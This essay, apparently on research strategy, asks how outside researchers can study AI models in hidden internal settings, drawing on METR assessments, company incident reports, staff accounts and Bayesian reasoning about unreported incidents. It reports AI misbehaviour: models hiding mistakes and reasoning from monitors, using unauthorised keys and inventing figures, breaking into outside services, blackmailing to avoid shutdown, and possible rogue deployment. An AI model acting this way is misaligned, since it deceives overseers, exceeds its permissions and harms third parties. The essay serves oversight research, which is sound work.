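For a researcher without special access, test environments currently deserve the top rank, including those that outside evaluators run. The models in them are very capable, failures have gone unnoticed for months, and known precautions would help. Training runs come second. The models there may be more capable, but outsiders can do less, and OpenAI's monitoring has improved. Restricted releases come third because the developer has logs and can cut users off. A serious theft or an unreported failure by a partner would justify moving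 them up.

### Reasons to study something else

Visible problems are usually easier to solve. The scoring rule accounts for this, but researchers may still overestimate what they can achieve in a setting they can't observe. They would have to study imitations of it, which can mislead. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI criticised scheming tests because many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being switched off, but most press coverage didn't make clear that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident, the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

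Researchers can imitate hidden settings more carefully. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. This shows that outsiders can study internal use, though it can't prove that real internal agents are safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A researcher should therefore use a low figure for the share of risk removed when asking what a model would really do, and a much higher one when asking whether a test machine can reach the internet.

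Work done too early may also be wasted. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the problem to nearsightedness, because distant threats are hard to see clearly. People who start now may choose the wrong risk, address it the wrong way, or solve something that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. In the worked example, a tenfold discount on the internal agents would reduce the share of risk removed from 0.005 to 0.0005, and the public chatbot would easily rank first.

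But Ord also described work that is worth more when done early. People should correct a wrong course as soon as possible. Training researchers, improving an organisation and recruiting others all bring benefits for longer if they start sooner. Some research also has what Ord called serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before, so adding people at the last minute doesn't help much.

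Making an inventory of settings helps set the course of research and takes a few weeks. Logging systems and access agreements are useful against many threats, including ones nobody has thought of, but they take a long time to negotiate. Ord would have left more specialized work until later, such as a detailed test for one particular kind of deception, or the metal cages that people discussed in 2014 to stop an AI from sending radio signals.

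The discount also depends on how far off the danger is. When Ord was writing, experts' median estimate for human-level AI was 2040. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord still thought human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, and *Broad Timelines* recommends spreading work across a portfolio because of that uncertainty. But internal agents that break into other companies already exist, so the case for waiting to study them is now weak, whatever one thinks about human-level AI.

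Another objection is that most harm occurs where AI is widely used, which is probably true so far. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI (Smith, 2025). The attackers used Claude, a public product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm over about eight months, including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. By contrast, the AISI incident harmed nobody as far as anyone knows.

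The scoring rule can account for this. If harm from the public chatbot were 250 instead of 100, its score would equal that of the internal agents. But known harm is a biased count, because people learn of public failures more often than hidden ones, although this doesn't justify assuming that the hidden ones are large. Past harm is also a poor guide to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

Widely used AI can also be hidden from outsiders. A bank that lets an agent decide on loans, or a hospital that lets one sort patients, may disclose as little about it as an AI company does about its research agents. Any failures would depend on the bank's data or the hospital's procedures, which the developer's tests can't fully reproduce. A researcher who finds this objection convincing should add such places to the inventory, because they involve many more people.

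### How much effort do hidden settings deserve?

A ranking shows where the next researcher should go, but sending everyone there would be a mistake. The first person to examine a neglected setting may find an open internet connection, but the fiftieth will probably find much less. If the second researcher in a setting adds half as much as the first, the tenth adds a tenth as much, and so on, then researchers should be divided in proportion to the settings' scores. With scores of 0.15 for internal agents and 0.06 for public chatbots, about 71 of 100 researchers should study internal agents and 29 should study public chatbots.

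Those figures are too uncertain to use as a budget, and nobody knows the current split. Access also limits how many people can usefully work on a hidden setting. Seventy-one researchers without access to internal agents would mostly hinder one another.

A research funder could still act on the parts that don't depend on the exact numbers. Two or three people might be enough to keep an inventory and rescore it with each generation of models, which would have caught the decision about internet access that AISI didn't revisit in time. Checks on test environments are worth funding now, at every developer and evaluator. Deeper research on internal agents and training runs should grow as researchers get more access, and funding for it will achieve more if some goes towards obtaining that access. Most researchers would stay on problems they can already see, at least for the next year or two.

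## How can outsiders get evidence about a setting they cannot see?

Until researchers get inside an AI company, they depend on six main channels for information about its unreleased models.

| Channel | What it can show | How fast | Who decides what to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment by invitation | How internal models perform in tests, and what private records say | One week to several months after the work ends | The company can withhold evidence; the assessor writes the conclusions |
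| Company risk reports | The company's argument that its risks are acceptable, with some data | Every few months | The company, sometimes with an outside reviewer |
| Incident disclosures | That a particular failure happened, and roughly how | Days in theory, often months | The company, unless a victim speaks first |
| Confidential filings to governments | Risk summaries and some incidents, for officials only | Within days for some incidents, otherwise quarterly | The company, within the legal minimum |
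| Whistleblowers | Documents and events the company would rather keep private | Unpredictable | The employee, within the limits of law and contract |
| Press accounts from staff | Opinions, disputes and worries inside the company | Days or weeks | The sources, then the reporters |

Invited assessment comes closest to watching a hidden setting directly, and METR has done the most to turn it into a method.

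### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, at regular intervals, instead of testing one model at a time. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). The companies also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts could be published, and METR wrote a public report about all four companies.

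METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge what the agents could do, according to its *Progress Report March - June 2026*. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. To judge whether the agents might misbehave, METR collected incidents from public documents, incidents that companies reported privately, and cases of cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. Its evidence about safeguards came from the companies' descriptions of their monitoring and from a METR staff member who spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

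METR concluded that the agents AI developers were using internally at the time could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

A periodic assessment of the whole company covers models the company never sells and changes to its monitoring between releases, which a test tied to a release does not. METR calls this approach much more promising for judging misalignment than the current standard.

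The pilot had serious limits, and most of what we know about them comes from METR itself. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Participants could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only where it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting detail is missing without any note.

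METR also had to stay on good terms with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators who depend on companies for voluntary access have to "stay on their good side". METR depends on the companies mainly for access. It takes no payment for this work, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, though companies do let it use their models for free.

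No company could veto the public report. Each received a draft a week before publication, but only as notice. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

Even assessors with good access can miss a lot. METR published on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. A week before publication, and so outside that period, an OpenAI agent left the first note on the message board that other agents used during the Hugging Face breach. Assessors who rely on a company's private incident records also miss incidents the company has not yet found. Anthropic could not have told METR in the spring about its January test incident because it discovered the incident only in August.

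### When the conclusions are public and the evidence is not

METR's next assessment examined a single company in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and they published their findings a week later, on 5 November. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

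That estimate includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released when METR reported. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Better testing of public models would not have settled whether it had, because the missing data points were unreleased models.

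But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information behind them, according to a METR statement reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that might help other AI developers. METR published a table of the key evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

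Anthropic's reason for redacting is plausible, since methods for speeding up AI research would also help less careful developers. But they would help commercial rivals too, and outsiders cannot tell which concern led to a particular redaction. Letting a second assessor see the unredacted evidence would help, because the public could then compare two independent judgements without learning the methods.

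### What companies report about themselves

A risk report sets out a company's reasoning, so readers can look for gaps in it even when they can't check the data. Outside review adds to this but takes time. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report came out in May.

Incident reports provide more concrete evidence. OpenAI published six on 16 September to launch its disclosure scheme. In one, models in training put instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from users. In another, a model used somebody else's access key without permission, then invented earnings figures it had failed to find.

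Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the company's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives deadlines of six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, can take longer and have no firm limit, although they are the cases outsiders most need to hear about.

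OpenAI took much longer to publish incidents before it had deadlines. Going by the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it took 38 days to publish a case it discovered on 9 August, 69 days for one from 9 July and 114 days for those from 25 May. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

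OpenAI warned that the six reports were neither complete nor evidence of how often its models misbehave. There is good reason to believe they are incomplete. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story, describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after others had reported it. Incident reports can therefore prove that a kind of failure happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

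Confidential filings could fill some of these gaps for officials, who can ask follow-up questions, but the public learns little from them directly. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices match California and EU requirements. Readers can infer from it what kind of information the company must give regulators, but not what it has told them.

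### OpenAI's posts of November 2026

On 18 November, OpenAI published two posts about its internal work, one of which updated its September figures on how much agents contribute to research. OpenAI supplied most of the numbers below. The mid-August figures come from its September post, and the September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

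| | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed alone | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed alone | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August), $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August), $11,000 (September) | $23,000 |

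The hours are the time a person would have needed. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The agents are therefore doing best at a job that people used to do, and in which a person might notice something odd.

The post also covered matters that outsiders could not have measured. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Researchers in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they worked out some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

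OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so some of the rise in success could come from easier tasks. Spending at list prices measures use, not results. None of these figures measures how often agents did something they shouldn't have.

The other post, on managing risk, contained less new information. OpenAI had announced on 23 October that it would train its strongest models without internet access, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. On 9 November it had also announced the system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The post brought these measures together and showed that OpenAI relies on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on a model's own good behaviour once staff give it wider access. It also stated that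 OpenAI monitors its frontier models in "most" deployment settings, a word that does not identify the exceptions.

In September, OpenAI called safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) an "aspirational north star". By November, Raj reports, it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. Outsiders would need to read some of these safety cases to tell whether OpenAI had made very fast progress or now accepts a simpler document under the same name.

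Companies' most believable statements are often those that make them look bad. In October, OpenAI admitted that its own testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service still connecting its training systems to the outside. Its September post also disclosed that in the week after the August restrictions on Astra began, the computing power used for work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of that drop. Total use in the training and testing work that OpenAI measured barely changed, even though the restrictions looked like a slowdown from outside.

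### What staff told Axios

Six days later, on 24 November, Axios published a much gloomier account, citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah, they described unreleased models so capable that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* adds that sources described tests in which keeping control was difficult and at times impossible. Some sources wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

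According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither reply, as reported, disputed the central claim that control was falling behind capability.

Other evidence supports parts of the Axios account. OpenAI's incident reports describe models that hid mistakes, and METR's work at Anthropic had just confirmed that the company held several unreleased models that were advancing quickly. The claim that executives might put profit ahead of safety has less support. It comes from employees Axios did not name, and both companies have delayed or withheld models at some disadvantage to themselves.

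It is harder to judge how many people share the worry. Two dozen people could be a large share of those who work on controlling models or a tiny share of all staff. Some of them did not work at either company, according to Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the article. Reporters also hear more from people who are upset.

Named statements avoid some of these problems. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* reports that in July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including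 Anthropic's chief executive, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for regulating the pace of development. Together these statements are strong evidence that serious concern is common among staff, but much weaker evidence about any particular model, because they report beliefs rather than test results.

A whistleblower with documents could supply the evidence that such statements lack, but employees have complained for years about obstacles to speaking out. In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed a letter that called whistleblower protections insufficient and objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from raising concerns (Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024)). After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the worried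 employees directly. A congressional hearing could also let lawmakers ask for the test results behind those employees' concerns.

### Why open companies look worse

Nearly all the evidence above concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. This is partly because they are at the frontier, but also because they publish a lot, METR has examined them closely and many of their staff talk to reporters. A company with less disclosure and outside scrutiny would get fewer bad headlines.

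If one company has ten serious incidents in a year and publishes six, while its competitor has thirty and publishes three, the first looks twice as bad on the public record despite having a third as many incidents. Customers, journalists and politicians who judge by that record would punish the better company and teach both to publish less. They would also penalize companies for searching for incidents. Anthropic found most of its test incidents only because it searched its old runs, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to announce.

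A company that reports no incidents may have had none. It may also have failed to notice one, as with Anthropic's January incident, noticed one but missed its significance, as at OpenAI in May and June, or decided that one didn't count, as with the wiki. More worryingly, training may have taught a model to hide the signs. METR's proposal for future assessments includes asking whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

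Some outside bodies try to reward openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Anthropic for publishing detailed documents about how it intends its models to behave, and OpenAI for strong external testing. This helps, but a company can score well on openness by publishing many documents that contain no bad news.

### How much should silence reassure anyone?

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a company had a serious internal incident last year. Suppose also that the company would notice such an incident half the time, recognize how serious it was in half of those cases, and publish 40% of the incidents it recognized as serious. The public would then hear about only 10% of serious incidents (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). All these numbers are invented.

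Among 1,000 companies in this position, 400 would have an incident, and 360 of those would stay silent. The other 600 would also be silent, because they had nothing to report. Of the 960 silent companies, 360 would have had an incident, which is 37.5%. A year without a report should therefore lower the researcher's estimate only slightly, from 40% to 37.5%.

In general, if *p* is the starting estimate and *r* is the chance that the public hears of an incident, the estimate after silence is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*). The result depends heavily on *r*:

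| Chance that the public hears of an incident | Estimate after a year of silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | about 6% |

Improving only one step doesn't help outsiders much. If the company in the example noticed every incident but changed nothing else, the chance of a public report would rise only to 20%, and without a report the estimate would still be about 35%. Better monitoring makes a company safer, but outsiders can learn much from its silence only if it also understands and publishes what it finds.

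The chance that an incident is reported also varies with its kind. An agent that breaks into another company leaves a victim who may report it, as Hugging Face did. If the public would hear of 60% of such cases, a year without reports would lower a 40% estimate that one had occurred to about 21%. An agent that secretly sabotages its own developer's safety research leaves no outside victim. If the reporting chance were 5%, the same estimate would fall only to about 39%. A year without reports is therefore modest evidence against break-ins and almost no evidence against internal sabotage. The 60% figure may itself be too high, because two of the victims in Anthropic's tests had not detected the attacks.

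The same reasoning favours evidence from people with access. METR counted "noteworthy absences of evidence" in its pilot. These deserve more weight than a lack of public reports because METR had seen incidents that companies reported privately, but they still provide little evidence about incidents the companies had missed.

### Research that needs no access

Outsiders can experiment on the models available to them. Researchers at Princeton, with colleagues from AISI and elsewhere, used what they call a shadow evaluation to test whether agents can do open-ended AI research (AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*). They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents each question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. Because the papers were unpublished,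 the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

The original authors reviewed both of the agents' papers and rejected them. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found that the agents abandoned promising ideas early because of poor data, and answered criticism by adding caveats. The method has weaknesses. It covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the result fits what OpenAI's researchers reported from inside the company, which was that most of the central ideas still came from people.

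Tests like this are more informative when the public model succeeds. If an agent anyone can use completes a task, the developer's stronger internal agent very probably can too, but if the public agent fails, the internal one may already be able to do it.

Outsiders can study a model more closely if its weights are downloadable, including what it can do once somebody removes its safeguards. METR lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, and it did three of them without the developer's involvement. All three examined Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Tests like these can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic monitors its staff, but researchers can publish everything they find and anyone can repeat the tests.

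Researchers can also watch the places where escaped agents turn up. The RubyGems intrusion and the Hugging Face breach both became public this way, before OpenAI acknowledged them. The people who run software registries, file-hosting sites and small wikis hold logs that no AI company controls. A shared format for reporting suspicious agent activity would let researchers connect attacks that their victims see as unrelated. Such reports would cover only agents that reach outside systems, but they would make it more likely that those cases become public without any developer's help.

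Anyone can also keep a dated record of what companies promise to publish and when they publish it. OpenAI has promised disclosure within six or twelve business days for simpler cases, and Anthropic's policy requires a risk report at least every six months. This record shows when a report is overdue, which is much better evidence of trouble than silence from a company that never promised anything.
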